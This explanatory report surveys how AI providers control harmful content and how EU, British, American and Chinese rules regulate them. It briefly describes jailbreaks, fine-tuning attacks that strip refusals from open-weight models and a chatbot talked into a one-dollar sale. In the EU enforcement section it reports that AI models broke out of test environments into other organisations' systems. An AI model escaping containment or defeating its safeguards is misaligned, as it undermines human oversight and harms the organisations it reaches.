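# Harmful-content controls and safety assurance at foundation-model providers

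## Who supplies an AI model, and where can harmful content be stopped?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, such as much of the public internet, so that it can support many different products, such as chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. The provider is the company that trains the model and offers it to others. Well-known providers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

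An AI model that can draft a wedding speech can also draft a threat, so governments and customers expect providers to keep their models from producing harmful content. Harmful content means text, images, audio or video that a law, a standard or the provider's own policy rules out. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that makes such content less likely or limits its effects. Safety assurance means the tests, records, staff and outside checks a provider uses to show that its safeguards work.

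All of this would be simpler if providers dealt directly with everyone who used their models. Often they don't.

### The chain from provider to user

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, by the software trade group BSA, describes a common arrangement in which one company develops a model, a second builds it into an application, and a third uses the application in its business, for instance to summarise financial documents. A cloud company may also run the model on its own machines. More and more of these applications are agents, systems in which a model plans steps and acts through tools such as a browser, email or a payment service. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), counts eight roles, but most problems arise between four parties: the provider, the agent builder (whoever makes the agent), the business that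 runs the agent, and the user.

A small company that sells kitchenware online, for example, gets more email than its staff can answer, so its one developer writes an agent. When a customer's email arrives, the shop's program sends it to a provider's programming interface (a channel through which software sends requests to the model), together with standing instructions about the shop's tone and refund policy. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool to look up an order or issue a refund. If the model requests a tool, the shop's program carries out the request, sends the result to the model, and gets back a reply. The reply goes to the customer without anyone at the shop reading it first. The shop is both the agent builder and the business that runs the agent, as small companies often are.

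The provider knows how it trained the model and how the model did in its own tests. It can retrain the model, tighten its filters or close the shop's account. But it sees only the order records that the program sends, and it can't tell whether a saucepan arrived broken. The shop knows whether it did, or can find out. The shop also writes the instructions, picks the tools and sets the largest refund the agent may pay, but it can't inspect the training data or change the model. The customer sees only the reply and can change only the email. But the email goes straight into the model, so a dishonest customer has more influence than one might think.

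CoSAI cites two incidents that show how this can go wrong. An airline's chatbot gave a customer information that contradicted the airline's bereavement policy, and the airline had to pay $812.02 in the Canadian case that followed. At a car dealership, a customer talked the chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Neither chatbot produced harmful content in the sense used here, but the refund agent shares their weakness. A stranger's messages can lead it to make a commitment, and it can also pay out money.

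The company that knows about a risk is rarely the one that can control it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the organisation using a system knows best what it will use it for, but may not know about failures that companies earlier in the supply chain have already found. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that typically no party can observe all the parts of a system and how they interact. They imagine an employee who types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's support chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's software labels the result a mental-health crisis, and a language model writes the crisis response. The company then has a formal report on someone who had a stressful moment. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed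 this problem.

AI models also affect people outside the supply chain. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of patients whose doctors use a model to take clinical notes. The main victim of harmful content is often an outsider too, since the person shown in a faked nude picture is seldom the person who requested it.

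### What counts as harmful content

Six kinds come up again and again in laws and in providers' policies.

- Child sexual abuse material: a user asks an image model for a sexual picture of a child.
- Intimate images made without consent: a pupil uploads a classmate's photo to a "nudify" app, which returns a fake nude.
- Encouragement of self-harm: a chatbot tells a distressed person that hurting themselves is a reasonable way to cope.
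- Incitement: a user orders a batch of posts urging readers to burn down a hostel for asylum seekers.
- Fraud: a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild who needs money tonight.
- Help with weapons: a user asks for working steps to make a nerve agent.

Nobody knows very well how common each of these is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. It also describes executives who transferred millions to fraudsters after hearing or seeing a fake. But most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and both schools and fraud victims have reasons not to report what happened.

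Of all harmful content, sexual images of children are the closest to being illegal everywhere. Almost every country bans photographs of real abuse, and legal disputes are usually about drawings and fully synthetic images. A provider can refuse requests for sexual images of children without asking who wants them or why. Labelling an image as synthetic doesn't prevent the harm, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone mistaking it for a photograph.

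Whether incitement is illegal depends much more on the country. In the United States, the Supreme Court has held since 1969 that the constitution protects even a call to violence, unless the speaker aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to bring it about. German law punishes stirring up hatred against a group well before that point, so the same post can be a crime in Germany and protected speech in the United States. Some laws on faked intimate images cover only sharing them, while others also cover making them. A provider can deal with these differences by writing a single usage policy that is stricter than some of the laws it operates under. Providers' legal duties also differ a good deal between Europe, Britain, the United States and China.

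Content related to fraud, self-harm and weapons is hard to filter because the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on the context. "Your refund is ready, please confirm your account details" is a normal message from the kitchenware shop's agent but the opening of a fraud when an impostor sends it. A nurse, a novelist and a teenager in despair may all ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Legitimate and harmful uses overlap heavily in biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, notes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that the pathogen data that lets a model help with vaccines could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A filter that reads only the text has to guess the purpose, so it may allow a dangerous request or refuse a legitimate one.

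Providers' most detailed published plans do not cover the six kinds evenly. The Frontier Model Forum report covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI. Developers' published safety frameworks set out which model abilities would call for stronger protection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these frameworks also give less weight to intimate images made without consent, though the Canadian provider Cohere lists child sexual exploitation in its framework. Because these documents focus on rare catastrophes, a provider may still have safeguards against more common harms that they leave out, but outsiders can read less about how those safeguards work.

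### Five points where a provider can act

A provider has five chances to stop harmful content, and they run from before training until long after release.

1. In the training data, the provider can take out harmful material before the model learns from it.
2. In the model's trained behaviour, further training can teach the model to decline harmful requests or to answer only the safe part.
3. By screening while the model runs, the provider can have separate detectors check requests and answers and block those they label harmful.
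4. Through accounts and access, the provider can decide who may use which abilities of the model, and can cut off customers who break the rules.
5. Through correction after release, the provider can repair, restrict or withdraw a model once a fault comes to light.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts its members' practices in nearly the same way, except that its fifth group covers help for outsiders, such as warnings shared with governments and other organisations.

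Providers use several of these controls at once because each one can fail. A model trained on carefully filtered data may still be able to assemble something dangerous from harmless pieces. Users get past trained refusals by rewording a request or splitting it into small, innocent-looking questions. Detectors miss some harmful content, and a banned customer can open a new account. Providers hope that if a request gets past one control, another will stop it. Whether that happens depends partly on how many controls the provider still operates, which depends on how it released the model.

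### App, programming interface or download

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Three forms of release matter most for harmful content. A provider can offer the model in its own app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can offer access through a programming interface, which is how the kitchenware shop gets its model. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, which is called an open-weight model.

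| Point of control | Provider's own app | Programming interface | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Full control | Full control | Control up to release; users can later add the missing knowledge |
| Trained behaviour | Full control | Mostly holds, but some interfaces let builders train the model further | Anyone can train it away |
| Screening | Provider screens the whole conversation | Provider or cloud host screens what the builder sends and receives | Happens only if whoever runs the model sets it up |
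| Accounts and access | Provider can suspend the user | Provider can suspend the builder, but may not know the builder's users | None over copies already downloaded |
| Correction | Provider changes the model for everyone | Provider changes the model for every builder | Provider can publish a new version but cannot recall the old one |

In its own app, the provider designs everything the user sees and uses, so it can show a helpline number, warn a user or look back over a long conversation. Through a programming interface, it still runs the model and can screen each request, but it receives only the text that the builder's program sends. The kitchenware shop's thousands of customers all reach the model through the shop's single account, and the provider doesn't know who they are.

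A provider is further removed from customers when a cloud company hosts its model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs other companies' models in a service named Bedrock, and according to AWS's *Data retention*, the providers do not receive customers' requests or the models' answers. They can still set terms for access. Anthropic requires human review for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so a customer who wants to use them on Bedrock normally has to let AWS keep requests and answers for up to 30 days and have AWS staff review them. Most models on the service carry no such condition. AWS also checks images for child sexual abuse material on its own initiative. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for blocking the request and reporting it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. If the kitchenware shop bought its model this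 way, AWS would be the company able to notice misuse, but only Anthropic could retrain the model.

Downloadable weights make the most difference to where harmful content can be stopped. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A hosting site can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

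Determined users can also remove the refusals built into a model they have downloaded. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Of the five points of control, the training data holds up best after a download, because a model that never learned a subject has to learn it from scratch. Even then, a user with the right documents can supply the missing information.

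Publishing weights still has benefits. Researchers can examine the model, people who could never afford to train one can adapt it to a neglected language, and a business can keep private data on its own computers. OpenAI also argued that releasing its gpt-oss models added little danger. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI deliberately trained the larger model for harmful biological work and found that on most tests at least one existing open model already performed nearly as well. This argument is fair for a single release but gets weaker when repeated for every release, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Open models also trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so a dangerous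 ability that a provider now keeps behind its screening may soon be available for download.

The kitchenware shop could download gpt-oss and run it itself, so that it no longer sends customers' emails to another company. However, OpenAI warns that some businesses will have to add their own safeguards to match those built into its interface and products, and here the shop's one developer would have to add them.

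## What do European, British and American rules require of a provider?

The European Union, Britain and the United States each lack a single law on what AI models may produce. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to manage the largest risks, and since December 2026 it has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. Britain relies on a law written for websites and search engines, which covers only some chatbots. In the United States, a few states make large developers publish their own safety plans.

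### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models (its name for foundation models) with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test such a model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it against theft.

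The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), which independent experts wrote. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a provider should work out what harm its model could do, decide whether the risk is acceptable, add safeguards if it isn't, and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

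Commitment 4 governs the decision to release. For each systemic risk, the provider normally defines tiers of measurable ability, at least one of which must be beyond what the model can do so far. A tier for biological weapons might start where a model gives a biology student real help with a known pathogen. The provider also describes in advance which safeguards each tier requires. It must leave a safety margin when judging the test results, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do and users may get round the safeguards. If the risk is still acceptable, the provider may go ahead. If it isn't, the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

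The weak point is that the provider chooses the tiers. It must justify them, but the Code doesn't set a probability or a number of deaths above which a risk is unacceptable. Two providers with equally dangerous models could set different tiers, reach opposite decisions and both argue that they had followed the Code.

Measure 5.1 deals with the safeguards themselves. They have to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code mentions two kinds of attack: jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its safeguards should prevent, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to strip out its refusals. It then gives eight examples of safeguards:

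1. filtering and cleaning the training data;
2. monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out;
3. training the model to refuse certain requests or answer them unhelpfully;
4. staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users or not publishing the weights at first;
5. giving other companies tools to reduce the risks;
6. techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour;
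7. techniques that make it safer for many agents to operate together, such as ways to identify them;
8. newer methods, such as making the model's written reasoning easier to inspect.

A provider doesn't have to use all eight. What counts as enough depends partly on how it releases the model, and the standard is much harder to meet with downloadable weights. Users can train the refusals out of a model they have downloaded, so refusal training alone would hardly count as robust. The provider of an open-weight model has to rely on leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or on evidence that the model isn't capable enough to add much risk.

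Because providers mostly test their own models, Measure 3.5 adds independent evaluation. After release, the provider gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. With that last version, evaluators can test what a successful jailbreaker would get, rather than only how well the model refuses. The provider can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who keep to basic rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate, and a provider can skip all of this if its model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model.

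Under Commitment 7, the provider must send the AI Office a Model Report before it puts the model on the market. The report lists the topics the model should refuse and includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. It must also describe the limits of its safeguards and compare the risk with and without those safeguards. For each relevant test, it supplies at least five random samples of testers' inputs and the model's outputs. Random selection makes it harder to show only favourable results, and the AI Office can ask for many more samples.

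### What the Code leaves out

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused. The duties in the EU AI Act bind all five companies whether or not they signed, so a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets them.

Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance either. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Under such a presumption, authorities would treat a company that follows the Code as obeying the law unless someone proved otherwise. Providers can still rely on the Code to argue that they comply if the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

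The Code's narrow scope is a bigger limitation for anyone worried about everyday harms. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it doesn't cover a start-up's small image generator. Providers it does cover must always deal with four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks, and a provider might conclude that mass-produced fraud is one. But a single scam email or fake nude isn't a systemic risk, however badly it hurts the victim. Of the six kinds of harmful content described earlier, only help with weapons clearly falls within the Code's scope.

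### The ban on sexual images of children and of people who haven't consented

The EU dealt with two of the other kinds separately. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act contained no ban on such images. The Council, which represents the national governments, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, about two months after X users made sexualised pictures of real people with the chatbot Grok. Parliament added a similar ban at the same time. The final ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

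The ban covers child sexual abuse material, and also realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It has three limbs:

- A company may not offer an AI system whose intended purpose is to make such material.
- A company may not offer a system that makes it as "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards.
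- A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, may not use one for the purpose of making such material.

In the EU, a company can't sell a "nudify" app that turns a classmate's photo into a fake nude, because making such images is the app's purpose. An app for adults who want nude pictures of themselves can stay on the market if it has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

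General image editors are harder to judge. Suppose users find that a harmless-sounding instruction undresses the person in most photos. The result is reproducible, and once the trick is circulating on a forum, the company can hardly call it unforeseeable, so it has to show that its safeguards were good enough. An image that nobody can reproduce wouldn't put the company in breach.

The ban probably doesn't cover the pupil who uploads the photo, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who sells fake nudes is a deployer, but a teenager who makes one to humiliate a classmate usually isn't. National criminal law, which the ban leaves in place, applies to the teenager instead.

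The ban on intimate images doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, physically impossible bodies, or edits that don't expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown, such as adjusting the brightness. The European Parliament and Council also exempted legitimate red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. A company that wants to know whether its image model can produce child abuse material may have to try to produce some, which could otherwise be a crime. But the exemption depends on a defence in national law, so the legal risk of the same test might vary between member states.

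### What "reasonable and adequate" may mean

These words are explained in a recital, one of the numbered notes that precede the binding articles of an EU law. Safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material, even when users make foreseeable attempts to get round them. The recital's examples, which overlap heavily with the Code's, include data cleaning, refusal training, filters on requests and results, usage restrictions and abuse detection. It also mentions "notice and action", a procedure in which people report material and the company responds.

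A company that keeps control of its system, for instance by running it on its own website, must do more because it can track misuse and act on it. When people get round the safeguards, the company has to take reasonable corrective measures. What counts as reasonable depends on how it released the system, for instance as a download.

The binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while under the recital that explains it, a sufficient reduction would be enough. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and users make a million, 10,000 images still get through. That is hard to call reliable prevention, but it might count as a sufficient reduction if no competitor does better. A recital can guide a court but can't override an article. Still, since no filter is perfect, regulators will probably have to settle for something near the recital's standard. Even then, the word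 "demonstrably" implies that a company needs test results as evidence.

The European Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for the EU ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore have to apply the ban for at least its first five weeks without final guidelines. In *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported the ban but warned that careless drafting could also prohibit legitimate uses.

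On the same day, a second rule began to apply to generative AI systems that were on the EU market before 2 August 2026. Their providers must now mark output as AI-generated in a form that software can read, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Newer systems never had this grace period. Marking may help expose a cloned voice or a forged document, but it does little to help the person shown in a fake nude.

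### Does the ban reach a company that supplies only a model?

The ban applies to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, Article 2 lists providers of AI systems and providers of general-purpose AI models separately. A recital in the original Act adds that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. On a literal reading, the ban therefore doesn't cover a company that only publishes the weights of an image model. A developer who adds an interface and offers the result to the public is the provider of a system and is responsible for the safeguards, even if working alone.

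One argument for a broader reading is that the test for foreseeable misuse covers a system's training and architecture, which the model's maker usually decides. Another is that the recital on safeguards mentions open-source releases, so the lawmakers clearly had some downloadable products in mind. This doesn't prove that they meant bare models, because a company can also release a complete system as open source, including its interface.

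Programming interfaces are harder to classify. The original Act counts offering a model through one as putting it on the market. But a service that takes a photo and an editing instruction, runs its own filters and returns an edited photo does nearly everything an app does except provide a user interface. It would be strange if that difference alone exempted the service from the ban.

The ban most likely covers a provider's own app. It probably also covers an image-editing service sold through an API, but probably not model weights released on their own. Excluding weights would leave a serious gap, because altered open-weight models are popular with people who make synthetic child abuse material.

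*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) asks the EU to extend its rules to the misuse of open-weight models. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Only eight were shown in manipulated images that were still online. For 22 members, the researchers found "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudify tool beside a politician's portrait or biography. A page of links isn't an AI system, so the paper asks for the rules to cover these sites as well.

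### The Commission's powers, fines and first cases

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents from a model's provider, test the model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

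Breaching the rules for models can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the ban on sexual images, the limit is €35 million or 7%. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized companies the lower of the two figures applies. Under the ban, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €700 million, while a nudify start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. The ban's most obvious targets may well be that small. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small websites, often offshore, from which even a modest fine may be hard to collect.

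Who enforces the ban depends on who made the model. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. The Office would normally handle a case about ChatGPT, and a national authority would handle one about a nudify app built on somebody else's model. If a national authority asks the Office to act on a system it supervises, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

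No formal case against a model provider had opened by 6 December 2026, but two were close. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about AI models that had broken out of test environments during the summer and got into other organisations' systems, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open proceedings in December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decision might slip into January and describes the cases as the first live test of the rules for general-purpose models. Because the cases concern break-ins by agents, they may do little to settle how good a provider's safeguards against harmful content have to be.

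### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain has no counterpart to the EU's rules for models. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 instead regulates services on which users can share content with one another, search services, and sites that publish pornography. The first two kinds must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it, and protect children from some content that is legal for adults. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

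Parliament drafted most of the UK's Online Safety Act before chatbots became popular, and the Act applies to them awkwardly. In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom explained when the Act covers generative AI. It covers platforms where users can make their own chatbots and share them with others, and it treats AI-generated posts like any other posts. A chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service, and a tool that can generate pornography needs effective age checks.

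This leaves out a chatbot that only talks to one person, doesn't search the web and can't make pornography. If a distressed teenager reads in another user's forum post that hurting yourself is a reasonable way to cope, the forum's operator has duties under the Act, but a plain chatbot's provider may have none if the chatbot generates the same words. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by making all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content, though this wouldn't necessarily help with bad advice that is legal to give. Because the Act regulates services, a company that only licenses its model to other businesses has no duties under it as a model supplier.

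### American states: publish a plan and keep to it

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's duties on model providers. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but it covers publication rather than model behavior. The main duties on providers come from the states.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous abilities, what they do to reduce the risk, how they use outside assessors and how they protect the model's weights. They must also publish a report with each new model, including a summary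 of their risk assessments. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for safeguards. California can punish a company that breaks its promises, but it has little to enforce if the company promised little. Publication at least lets customers, journalists and competitors see how little the company promised. The law covers an even narrower range of risks than the EU Code. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Other California laws deal with some everyday harms. For example, SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm.

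New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

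Audits are useful because without them outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that it followed its plan. How much they add depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework could give a perfect rating to a company that faithfully carried out a weak plan.

These laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

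### NIST's draft guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary technical standards, seemed likely for a while to supply the detail that the state laws lack. It published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The guidance advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, manage it before release and watch for misuse afterwards. When NIST announced the first draft, it named sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the guidance was broader than either the EU Code or SB 53.

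The comment period on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed in March 2025, and no final version followed that year. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute, which had issued the draft, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies can still use AI 800-1 as a checklist, but it is still only a draft, and even a final version would have been voluntary.

### Are "appropriate" and "state of the art" too vague to enforce?

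A company facing a fine of 3% or 7% of its turnover has good reason to ask exactly what it must do. "Appropriate" safeguards could mean almost anything, and a court may hesitate to punish a company for breaking a rule when nobody could have known in advance what it required. A fixed list of requirements, such as a filter with a specified detection rate, would be easier to follow and enforce.

Such a list would become outdated. One written in 2022 might have prescribed keyword filters and omitted models' written reasoning, which outside evaluators should now be able to see under the Code. Attackers could also learn from the list exactly which controls to get round, and companies would have little reason to do more than it required. The Code leaves room for better methods, and Samwald and colleagues would credit a provider with advancing the state of the art if it achieved equal or better safety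 more efficiently by other means.

The Code's vague terms are also easier to enforce than they look, because the provider has to specify what they mean. Once a provider has told the AI Office which tiers it uses, why its risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement, the Office can check those statements against the provider's own test results. This check works well for catching a provider that ignores its own evidence, but much less well for catching one that set its tiers too high.

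The "state of the art" standard has its own flaw, because companies are judged against each other. If every image editor on the market fails to block the same workaround, they can all claim to meet the standard. The ban on sexual images is less vulnerable to this problem because its safeguards must also demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce it. A regulator can test that by entering the workaround and checking the output.

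## What does China's national standard require, and how is compliance tested?

Under China's national standard for generative AI, a provider writes at least 2,000 test questions, puts at least 1,000 of them to its model, and passes if at least 90% of the answers are free of the 31 risks the standard lists. The EU asks for "adequate" or "robust" safeguards and mostly leaves providers to work out what that means.

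The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, translated it into English in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Some of the companies that must meet the standard helped draft it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud.

### Which services have to file

The standard adds detail to the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. But it left the process and criteria unclear, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

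Providers of such services also have to file them with the regulator, a process that works much like applying for a licence. According to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise based on a 2024 draft, providers submit their rules for labelling training examples, their list of blocked keywords and their test questions. The authorities then run their own tests on the model before launch. A generative product also needs a separate filing for its algorithm, an arrangement that the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

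An app that just calls a model someone else has already filed needs only to register with a local office. Apps must show users which model they run on and its filing or registration number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so registrations more than doubled in ten months.

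A Chinese version of the kitchenware shop would therefore at most have to register. It might not have to register at all, because an agent that discusses saucepans with individual customers has little influence on public opinion.

China's cybersecurity standards committee first tried to supply the missing detail in February 2024, in a technical document known as TC260-003. It already listed the 31 risks and many of the numbers that appear in the national standard. It had no legal force, but Geopolitechs points out that it was the only official text on the subject and that companies widely follow such documents when the regulator backs them.

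The national standard omits two provisions of its 2024 predecessor. The first barred companies from building public services on a third party's foundation model unless that model had been filed, which threatened start-ups that relied on Meta's Llama 2. The second told developers to watch for long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons. Bit Wise noted that the draft national standard dropped this second provision, and the final version doesn't restore it.

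The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law just by not following it. But a provider has to give the authorities evidence when it files, and the standard's introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports.

### The 31 risks

The standard sorts the risks into five groups and expects more testing for some groups than for others.

| Group | Risk types | Examples | Minimum keywords per type | Minimum test questions per type |
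|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, using their likeness, defamation, invading privacy | None | 20 |
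| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine, counselling or finance | None | 20 |

Most of the six kinds of harmful content described earlier fit in this list. Incitement belongs in the first group, as do sexual images of children, which count as pornography. Fake nudes also violate the rights to likeness and privacy, and encouraging self-harm endangers someone's health. Fraud and help with weapons have no entry of their own, but the catch-all for other illegal content would presumably cover both. The EU Code has nearly the opposite emphasis.

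The first group mixes content that most countries ban with political speech that democracies protect. An answer that harms "the national image" counts against a model as much as one that promotes terrorism. A model would presumably lose a point for accurately describing how soldiers fired on protesters in Beijing in 1989.

### From the training data to the running service

The first requirements concern data. Before collecting from a source, which can be a website's domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset, the provider checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning that it falls under any of the 29 risk types in the first four groups, the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider samples the data again and may not train on it if it exceeds the same limit. The rule is rather blunt because it applies to whole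 sources. If 6% of a forum's posts are bad, the provider can't collect the harmless ones either, whereas a forum with 4% bad posts passes to the next stage.

At that stage the provider must filter all the remaining data, using keywords, classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) or people. The standard then suggests two checks. Reviewers examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software then checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean. The second threshold is probably higher because software misses problems that a person would spot. A set of a billion documents could meet it and contain 20 million bad ones.

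Some of the data rules look close to impossible to follow. If a sample of 4,000 items contains personal information, the provider should be able to show the consent of every person concerned or another legal ground, which would be very hard for text gathered from millions of websites. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the draft's rules on tracing data and respecting intellectual property were hard to enforce.

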